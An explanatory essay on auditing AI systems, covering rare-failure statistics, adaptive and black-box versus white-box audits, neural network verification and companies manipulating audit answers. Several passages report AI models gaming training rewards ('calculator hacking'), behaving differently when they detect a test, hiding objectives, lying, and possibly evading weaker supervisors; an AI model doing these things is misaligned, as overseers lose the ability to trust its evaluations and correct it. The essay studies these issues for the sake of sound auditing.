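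A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough to make an attack a good test. If an attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5. Five such failures together lower the odds less than one failure of the more discriminating kind of attack.

These percentages are illustrations. To measure the first, auditors would have to try the attack on a model they know is dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results. The second is harder to measure because auditors would need a model they already know is acceptable. Even a discriminating test covers only the danger it targets, so the auditor with the screen reader would learn nothing about applicants with gaps in their employment history.

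Researchers have also found ways to estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting for them to happen:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, then corrects mathematically for the change. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary testing would need.
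- Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each test prompt comes to producing harm, and extrapolate from the worst ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search in stages for prompts that cause more and more extreme behaviour, such as endless repetition, while keeping track of how unusual those prompts are. They needed as few as 200 tests.

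According to Kaur, the most important open question about the boundary is how adaptive testing behaves in this range. These methods suggest that the boundary is less rigid than the formula for clean results implies, because they get more information from each test than a pass or fail. But the first method needs white-box access, and a factor of ten is a wide margin for a catastrophic risk. Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, and warn that the probabilities do not estimate what happens in real use.

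### Independence, realistic inputs and scoring

The rule of three and Kaur's formula both assume that the tests are independent. In practice, test writers often produce many variations on the same prompt, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Kaur gives a standard correction in which the effective number of tests is

*n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. Similarly, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial and not a hundred.

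The test inputs must also represent real use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of test inputs be identical to that of real inputs, because a single missing input can matter. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs activates. The developer's records of past use usually omit this mode because it seems irrelevant to normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail each time, and the old records would not have revealed this, however many failure-free hours they contained.

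Public collections of harmful prompts differ clearly from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection with 9,089 real requests and found that the collections' prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. The collections may still represent what attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public record of real attacks to compare them with.

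Companies can get closer with their own data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. However, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training rewards, 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They blamed most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved. An upper limit based on the rule of three would not have allowed for this kind of error, or for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

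Finally, the auditors need a fixed rule for what counts as a failure, and they must catch every failure. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. Kaur points out that a stricter rule, which also counts borderline answers, can make a rare harm measurable by raising the failure rate. But auditors who change the rule after seeing the answers can turn almost any result into a clean one.

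### Whether accumulated risk makes disaster certain

Raji and colleagues draw a more sweeping conclusion from small probabilities, that nobody can ever be satisfied with safety standards. Citing the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two theorems in probability theory, they write that the tiny risks of individual events add up in a complex system, and that "if this grows without bound, the probability of catastrophe goes to one". If this were always true, even an audit that established a very low failure rate could only show that disaster would come later.

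Let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on be the probabilities of a catastrophe in each successive year. The first lemma is that if these probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many catastrophes will happen, possibly none. The second is that if the sum is infinite *and* the years are independent, catastrophes will keep happening forever. Both conclusions hold with probability 1.

The argument works if the risk stays constant. With an independent 1% risk every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37% over a century and less than 1% over five centuries.

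A catastrophe is not inevitable if the yearly risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks add up to 2%, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is at most 2%.

A slower fall in risk may not be enough to prevent eventual catastrophe. If the risk is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. But the chance of catastrophe would take nearly 10³⁰ years to reach 50%. The lemmas concern an infinite future, so an auditor can't use them to determine whether a system is safe enough for the ten years in which people will use it.

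Littlewood and Strigini's formula, *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), has the same property. The predicted failure rate falls with every clean hour, yet the chance of surviving forever is zero. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of surviving another million is about 0.1%. The formula is pessimistic partly because it assumes an observer who gives no weight to the possibility that the system has no faults.

That possibility breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system contains a defect that causes a catastrophe every year, and a 99% chance that it contains no dangerous defect. Someone who doesn't know which is true would put the risk at 1% in every future year, and those yearly risks add up to infinity. But there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe ever happens. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini recommend collecting evidence about this "probability of perfection",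 which is especially useful for systems with long lives.

Raji and colleagues allow for falling risk, since they say disaster becomes inevitable without continuous active measures. Their advice to stay vigilant seems right even though disaster isn't mathematically certain. An auditor can measure this year's failure rate, but whether the risk keeps falling depends on what the company does later. A claim about risk should therefore specify a period or number of uses along with the rate.

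### Choosing tests along the way

So far the auditors have fixed the number of tests in advance. Real auditors often look at the early results, investigate whatever seems suspicious and stop when they are satisfied. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it invalidates the usual statistics. An auditor who runs a standard significance test after every result, and stops only when the result is significant, will eventually "find" a problem in a system that has none.

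*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the system should answer at least 80% of questions correctly in every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with $1 and bets that some group does worse, choosing each next case however she likes. Under one simple set of odds, each wrong answer doubles her money and each right answer multiplies it by 0.75. If the system is right exactly 80% of the time, she breaks even on average, because 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

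If the system meets the standard, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. She can therefore stop and report a failure as soon as she reaches it, with at most that risk of a false alarm. In a group where the system is wrong half the time, 20 cases with 10 wrong answers would leave her with about $58.

To pass a system, the auditor must make a separate bet against the claim that their search strategy will eventually find a bad group. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance. An auditor can therefore fail a system early but can pass it only after using up that budget.

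In simulations where the system had a known weakness in chemistry questions, an auditor who knew where to look could prove the failure with about 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed it, and the system passed. Those passes were statistically valid for the particular audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could easily take them as evidence that the system has no weaknesses. They show that a pass supports that conclusion only if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find a group of cases the system handles badly whenever one exists.

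Another test of the method used software that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

The method lets auditors follow their suspicions without losing statistical validity, but it doesn't make rare failures much easier to rule out. In these experiments, a bad group had to include at least 5% of cases, which is far more common than a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

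### What a found failure shows

A single failure can disprove a safety claim that thousands of clean tests would leave unproven. If a developer claims that its model cannot explain how to make a nerve agent, one correct explanation from the model refutes the claim, provided others can reproduce the output. Kaur calculates that if the procedure for confirming such findings has a 1% false positive rate, a confirmed finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100. A clean result on rare harms barely changes those odds.

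The best-known example in algorithm auditing is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They gave 1,270 photographs of members of parliament to commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. No program was wrong on more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong on 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The set included only 271 darker-skinned women, far too few to rule out a rare error but enough to detect such a common one, since the margin of error was about 6 percentage points either way.

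*Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, reported that all three companies had released new versions and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The follow-up also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's was wrong on 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's on 22.5%. These results suggest that publishing the failures pushed the named companies to fix them, though a comparison of five companies can't rule out other explanations. The follow-up used the same photographs as the first audit, so it could not show how much the programs had improved on other faces.

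Repairing a failure may introduce another fault, so Littlewood recommends treating repaired software as a new program and counting only the tests since the last repair. A company that finds and fixes one failure after 9,999 clean tests would then have to restart its count at zero.

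## Access to internals, and whether proof can replace testing

An auditor who can only run a system has to estimate its behaviour from a sample of its answers. Examining its internals can be quicker and more conclusive. The auditors of the applicant-ranking tool read its code to find out whether names affected the score, so they did not have to submit thousands of applications under different names. Some computer scientists have hoped to go further and prove that a program behaves correctly on every possible input.

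### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds a model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or weights would alter the answer. It also lets auditors fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how developers built and use the system, such as training data, documents and internal test results, as well as help from staff.

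| Access to the ranking tool | A conclusion it could support | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Applications with blank fields get low ranks | Why this happens, and what the tool does with kinds of application nobody tried |
| White-box | The name field cannot affect the score | Whether people with high scores do the job well |
| Documents and staff | The vendor trained the tool on one employer's past hires and knew about the blank fields | How the current version behaves |

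Casper and colleagues see five problems with black-box audits. An AI system has so many possible inputs that auditors must guess which to try, and can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. Their choice of questions can produce misleading results, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the system's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw. Explanations of a system's decisions based only on its outputs are often wrong, and so are language models' explanations of their own decisions. Finally, auditors learn little about how to fix the problems they find.

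White-box access helps with several of these problems. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, which is usually much faster than guessing. Casper and colleagues note that people developed some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on an open model first. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. In several studies, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

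Auditors may also be able to show that a model lacks some piece of information. For example, they may want to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, they can only collect examples in which the answers don't change. With white-box access, they can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than a list of examples, though the classifier may have been too weak to detect the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and they call white-box and outside-the-box access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

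### Whether harm occurs, or why

Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out black-box audits, answered all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She does not have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated real people. She thinks an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong. If an algorithm treats Black patients badly, the auditor only has to establish that, and engineers should find the faulty component. She thinks combining the jobs would create a conflict of interest, since people paid to fix problems have a reason to find fixable ones. She does not care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, and she considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense".

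The two sides are mostly arguing about different claims. O'Neil's audits check whether a system passes a discrimination test. They also measure how much harm the system did during the period the records cover, which is evidence about whether its risk is below a stated level. Auditors can do both without knowing what caused the results. For example, they can calculate an impact ratio without seeing any code.

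Casper and colleagues are also concerned with risk, but in systems that may have no history and from failures that are rare or occur only when an attacker provokes them. The worst-case behaviour they study bears closely on whether a system is safe without qualification, although they do not argue that any kind of access could establish that it is. Neither side says much about adequacy, and the job-performance data that would support a claim of adequacy are not inside the ranking tool.

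O'Neil's reply is therefore convincing for a hiring tool that an employer has used for a year, but much less so for a chatbot that its developer plans to release next week. The disagreement is also partly about terminology. O'Neil relies on historical records that an auditor who could only query the system would not have, and Casper and colleagues would arguably count those records as outside-the-box access.

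Knowing why a system behaves as it does can also help an auditor predict harm. Suppose the ranking tool passes every discrimination test, but an auditor discovers that it rewards phrases from one university's careers guide. The auditor can predict that applicants from elsewhere will be harmed if they start to apply. Someone who only repeats the tests will discover the harm after it has affected people.

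Cen and Alur take a position between the two in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*. Black-box audits are cheap, protect trade secrets and still work when a developer changes the algorithm. But they can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they may not produce the evidence needed in court. Cen and Alur also write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the AI would behave in practice, but this is true only if the company gives the auditor the system's real answers and the system behaves the same way during testing.

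### How much access an audit needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much different resources help an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks. In each task they varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and how large it was, with size representing the auditor's computing power.

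The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from access makes sense because the gap is calculated from the outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

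In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the classifier's answer to a different input. The measure of success was the chance that the probe rated a random dishonest reply as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05.

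The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| What the probe could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Replies and word probabilities, but no hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 conversations did slightly better than one with 30 times as many conversations and no hidden layers. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, so a minimum access rule that suits one model may not suit another.

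These results support both sides of the earlier dispute. Access to internals hardly matters for O'Neil's kind of question, but it matters a great deal for detecting deception, although most of the benefit for language models came from access to a single layer. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary query access did not.

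But white-box evidence can mislead too. The probes were trained on conversations in which someone had told the model to lie. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on new lies of that kind but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, they did no better than guessing on two of the models. More access sometimes lowered the scores on unfamiliar lies. An auditor who reported only the 0.99 would greatly overstate how well the probes detect lies.

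The study can't establish a general minimum for audits, because it covers three tasks and a better probe might do more with the same resources. The study also required known answers to train on, which real auditors often lack.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

An auditor with full access may still be testing only a sample of inputs, because reading a program does not always reveal what it will do. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, compared trying a program on examples to checking a theorem by substituting numbers, and called the practice "a mathematical disgrace". He wanted programmers instead to prove that a program meets its specification and have a computer check the proof.

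Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem limits how far anyone can automate proofs about what programs do. It covers questions such as "Does this program ever reject an applicant?" If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program ever rejects an applicant. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then, if *P* stops, rejects an applicant. The new program rejects someone exactly when *P* stops. We could therefore use the checker to tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

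Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. If a program ranks applications only by the date they arrived, the proof that it ignores names takes one line. The theorem also allows checkers that sometimes answer "unknown" or that work only for a limited class of programs.

Many neural networks belong to such a class. A network that makes one pass from input to output always stops after a fixed number of steps, so it is hard to check because of the amount of computation required, not because of Rice's theorem. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network. A verifier that must always reach an answer may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. An AI agent that writes and runs its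 own programs is closer to the general case that Rice's theorem covers.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

To prove something about a network, a verifier needs a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. The most studied property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at a photograph it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every image that can be made by changing each pixel by up to some small amount. There are far too many of these images to test, so the verifier calculates limits on the outputs instead.

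A small example adapted from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how this works. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The network calculates

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂, *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and then *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂.

Suppose the verifier has to prove that *z* never exceeds 3. The simplest method works out a range for each step. Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so *z* lies between −4 and 4. The verifier has to answer "unknown", because this method ignores that *y*₁ and *y*₂ can't both be 2.

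One remedy is for the verifier to track how each step depends on the original inputs. It then finds that *z* = 2*x*₁, which never exceeds 2. The verifier can also split the problem into cases. If *x*₂ is between 0 and 1, then *y*₁ is at most 2 and *y*₂ is at most 1, so *z* is at most 3. The same limit holds if *x*₂ is between −1 and 0. These two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. Modern verifiers combine both methods, but the number of cases can double with every split.

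Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that verifiers faced in an annual contest. These are some of the networks:

| Task of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Keeping a controlled system stable | 275 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 |
| Avoiding collisions between aircraft | 13,000 |
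| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Sorting images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| Classifying images with VGGNet16 | 138 million |

The contest set these network sizes, and a verifier could run out of time on any of them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two graphics processors to complete a proof for one of the networks that sort images into 100 classes. Memory is a serious constraint, since the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier starts.

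Proofs about language models are at a much earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculated guaranteed limits on the outputs of transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with up to 265,000 parameters. The largest took about 54 seconds per input. The largest model in Goyal and colleagues' study has about 270,000 times as many parameters. On BERT-tiny, a very small language model that judged whether sentences were positive or negative, the method certified 27 to 29 of 30 samples against very small numerical changes.

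Text is also difficult because there are so many possible prompts. A model that recognises 50,000 different tokens (words or parts of words) can receive about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access might have to try every one, since any prompt it skipped could be the exception. Practical proofs therefore need a set of inputs defined by a rule, such as all prompts that fit a template. A developer could instead force the model's answers to change only gradually as the input changes, but according to the paper, this makes models less accurate and still gives weak guarantees.

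Sampling is also a problem for proofs of local robustness, because each proof covers every small change to one input but doesn't cover other inputs. The contest had 200 test problems for the networks that sort images into 100 classes. Even if a verifier proved robustness at 200 randomly chosen photographs, by the rule of three up to 1.5% of similar photographs could still lack it.

### Smith: a proof relates a program to a specification

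Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued that even if verifiers overcame all these limits, people would still misunderstand what they had proved. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) describes how, on October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar had detected its own signals reflecting off the rising moon. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time, and did not retaliate.

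A proof that the station's software was correct would probably not have helped. Such a proof shows that the program agrees with its specification, but the people who write both rely on a simplified model of the world, and in this case nobody had put the moon in the model. The proof does not show whether the model agrees with the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

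His simplest example is a program for factoring numbers. The specification requires it to take a number *C* and find *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves that the program does this, enters 14 and gets back 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. If the programmer corrects this, the program could still answer −1 and −14.

Smith saw some value in proofs, because people who try to write one have to make their assumptions explicit and often find mistakes. But he thought a proof could only supplement experience of real use, not replace it. Simulations don't solve the problem either, because their designers build them from the same kind of model that proofs rely on. O'Neil's records of real people therefore have a value that no proof has, since they may include someone the designers never imagined.

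Smith wrote when proofs covered programs of a few hundred lines at most, but his argument does not depend on how long the programs are. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, later made a similar point in a column quoted by the computing blogger egdaylight, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, proofs that software meets its requirements would prevent few of these accidents.

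### Fetzer: a proof does not cover the physical machine

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) objected to a different step. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, which people can only learn about from experience. A chip may overheat, or a stray particle may flip a bit in memory. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

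Ten computer scientists replied with a furious letter, published in 1989 under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*. They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, because people who verified programs did not claim to give an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had claimed something very close to it. Hoare had written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Others who repeated the quotation left out his qualification "in any given environment".

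In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the mathematician Jon Barwise tried to settle the dispute. He agreed that a proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer and that no one can prove that the model fits the machine. But this is true of all applied mathematics, and engineers still rely on it when they have good evidence for their models. The evidence is unusually good for computers, because people designed them to behave like the model. Barwise thought modelling the computer itself was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the people who use it and the place where it operates.

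Barwise's answer seems right. Fetzer's argument rules out certainty about physical machines, but no argument about physical objects can provide certainty, and an auditor doesn't need it to show that a risk is below one in a million.

Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019), a message to a system-safety mailing list, offers a much shorter refutation. A specification that is logically equivalent to "true" demands nothing, so every program meets it and the proof takes one step. Program verification is therefore possible. The argument is correct, but it illustrates Smith's objection, because nobody learns anything about a program from a proof that it meets an empty specification. ASB 018, the loosely worded standard for DNA software, was nearly empty in this sense.

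Fetzer's gap between program and machine causes practical trouble for neural networks. Many verifiers model networks using exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and different computers may round differently. A network can therefore satisfy a property in exact arithmetic but violate it by a tiny amount when it runs. Ladner and colleagues explain that under the contest's earlier rules, one tool could prove a property, another could present a counterexample to it, and the judges might have to accept both. The 2026 contest required a specific version of the software that checks counterexamples. This makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but the organisers acknowledge that another implementation might give different verdicts.

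### Who verifies the verifier

A proof that a person or program has checked is only as trustworthy as the checker. Someone could verify the checker, but then they would need to trust whatever they used to verify it. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, calls this an infinite regress of verifiers. Each additional check makes an error less likely, but no number of checks can rule one out completely.

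Verifiers make mistakes. The 2026 contest deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one. One team blamed a last-minute bug for its tool's invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck, the tool that came second, was developed over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The organisers generally did not know the right answers beforehand. They could check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they had no equally simple check for an answer of "proved", which stood unless another tool found a valid counterexample.

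The usual reply to the regress is to separate finding a proof from checking it. The program that searches for a proof can be large and buggy, provided it writes out every step. A second program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. This checker can be short enough for several people to read in full. A bug in the search program may prevent it from finding a proof, but can't make a sound checker accept an invalid one. Auditors have to trust only the checker, the computer that runs it and the rules of logic.

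They can reduce the remaining doubt by running a second checker that another team wrote. The two checkers might share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's 27 versions of a program often did, but the chance of error can still become much smaller than the other risks in an audit. Yampolskiy is right that this chance never reaches zero. That is another reason to reject an unqualified claim that a system is safe, but it hardly affects a claim that the risk is below some stated level.

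*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a stronger version of the regress for AGI, a hypothetical AI with abilities as general as a person's. According to the paper, if developers use one AGI to supervise another, Rice's theorem applies to the supervisor too, so the developers have the same gap in their knowledge about the supervisor. If the supervisor is weaker than the system it oversees, the supervisor could miss changes that the system makes to itself.

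These results concern supervisors that must judge any system they might be given. They do not show that a particular system will evade its supervisor, and they do not rule out building a system together with a proof of its behaviour. A small proof checker can catch the errors of mathematicians far more capable than it is, because they have to supply every step. The harder problem for AGI is to say precisely what the proof should establish.

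### The doubts that remain in the specification

If the auditors of the ranking tool prove that changing an applicant's stated sex never changes the score, and a small checker confirms the proof, they no longer have to worry that some application they didn't test breaks this rule.

Other doubts about the tool are now doubts about the rule:

| Question about the tool | What the proof contributes |
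|---|---|
| Does stated sex affect any applicant's score? | It doesn't, if the computer runs the program that the auditors examined |
| Does the tool meet the four-fifths rule? | Very little, because the answer depends on who applies and how many the employer interviews |
| Do the applicants it ranks highly make good supervisors? | Nothing, because the program contains no facts about their later work |
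| Did the auditors choose the right rule? | Nothing, because the proof takes the rule as given |

A tool can satisfy the rule and still select far fewer women than men. If it ranks people with employment gaps low, and more women than men have such gaps, the impact ratio could easily be below 0.8. The auditors could add a rule that gaps must not affect the score and prove that the tool satisfies it too, but someone would first have to notice the problem, probably by looking at real applicants.

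The auditors can at least write down what they want to prove about the ranking tool. To prove that a chatbot never explains how to make a nerve agent, an auditor would need a formal definition of such an explanation, covering every language, paraphrase and partial hint. If the definition left out explanations spread over ten innocent-looking answers, the chatbot could still give them even though the proof was valid.

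## Dependence on the audited company for evidence, access and pay

Auditors get most of their evidence from the company they are examining, and that company often chooses them, pays them and reads the report before anyone else. A proof about the ranking tool's code, for example, is useful to an employer only if the vendor runs the code it gave the auditors. Test answers, hiring logs and training records raise the same problem.

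### Answers from a single source

Suppose the auditors can examine the ranking tool only through an interface that the vendor built for the audit. They submit 1,000 applications, and the answers meet the four-fifths rule. Either the tool meets the rule, or the vendor altered the answers so that they would. Both could produce the same answers, so the auditors can't tell from the answers which happened.

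In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the company controls the auditor's only source of answers and alters those answers so that they meet the criteria, the auditor cannot detect the alteration, however many queries they send. More queries reduce the sampling error only in the auditor's measurement of the interface, which may not match the system that real applicants face.

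The proof assumes that the company can recognise the audit's queries. Auditors who use a public product as ordinary customers do avoid much of the problem, but many systems have no public version, and regulators often have to announce their audits.

The proof also doesn't show how often companies cheat, though a few cases are suggestive. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite researchers who found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and deleted the advertisements those searches found. Other discrepancies may be accidental, and a good check should catch those too.

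Some AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if their developer is completely honest.

### An outside reference

The most direct remedy is a second source of evidence that the company does not control. The auditors of the ranking tool could ask 100 real applicants what they submitted and whether they got an interview, then send the same applications through the vendor's interface and compare the results.

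The two sources will rarely match perfectly, because some applicants will misremember what they wrote. Suppose this produces a mismatch 5% of the time when the vendor is honest. The auditors should then expect about 5 mismatches, and there is only a 3% chance of 10 or more. If the vendor altered 10% of the answers, the mismatch rate would be

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%.

The first term covers altered answers that the reference correctly contradicts, and the second covers genuine answers that it wrongly contradicts. The auditors would now have a 91% chance of seeing at least 10 mismatches.

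Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this approach on census data, using a reference that inferred people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy. Even with this imperfect reference, an auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks detected manipulation 70% of the time.

But the auditors have to know how often applicants misremember their applications, and they must get that figure independently of the company. If the company told them it was 14%, 14 mismatches would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who accepts the company's figure is no better off than one with a single source.

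They also recommend separate verdicts on whether the system is fair and whether the company altered its answers. A regulator would probably want to treat a vendor with a biased tool differently from one that also concealed the bias.

Checking a company's records against an outside source can also help auditors. In the PIP breast implant fraud, the gel supplier's sales records would have been much better evidence than PIP's own invoices.

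### Knowing what answers to expect

Auditors with no second source of a system's answers may still know roughly how a competent system would answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much this helps. The auditor first defines a set of plausible models. For the ranking tool, these might be all the models that mostly agree with experienced recruiters on a set of sample applications. The auditor then checks whether the vendor's answers are fair and whether a plausible model could have produced them. If the vendor changes many answers to look fair, the results may no longer match any plausible model.

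This works only if the auditor keeps the set secret. A company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can choose answers that are both plausible and fair whenever such answers exist. Auditors therefore can't rely on a public dataset for this purpose.

The guarantees also assume that the plausible set includes every honest company's model. An auditor who defines the set narrowly may accuse an honest company whose model is merely unusual. Defining it more broadly reduces that risk but leaves room to hide more unfairness.

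Knowing what type of model a company uses helps an auditor less if the model is very flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company that can replace its model after the audit, provided the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. If the model is simple, the auditor may learn a lot from those answers about how it treats other cases. But if it is flexible enough to fit any data, the auditor learns nothing about other cases, and no way of choosing the queries is better than picking them at random. Modern models tend to be very flexible, and the researchers hope their results will persuade regulators to ask for more than black-box access.

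### Hiding the audit among other questions

A company can't tailor its answers to an audit if it doesn't know which questions the auditors will look at. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a protocol based on this idea:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large pool of cases, for example 2,000 applications.
2. The company records its answer to every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which would expose any later change.
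3. The auditor retrieves the answers to 400 cases chosen at random. They use private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones.

The company reveals no more about its model than it would in an ordinary audit of 400 cases. The extra computing is modest, since each lookup took less than four seconds even in the largest database that Godinot and colleagues tried.

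The auditor also includes some check questions, whose true answers they know from elsewhere. If the company alters the answer to one of these, the auditor catches it. The probability of catching at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ,

where

- *n* is the number of questions
- *m* is the number of answers the company altered
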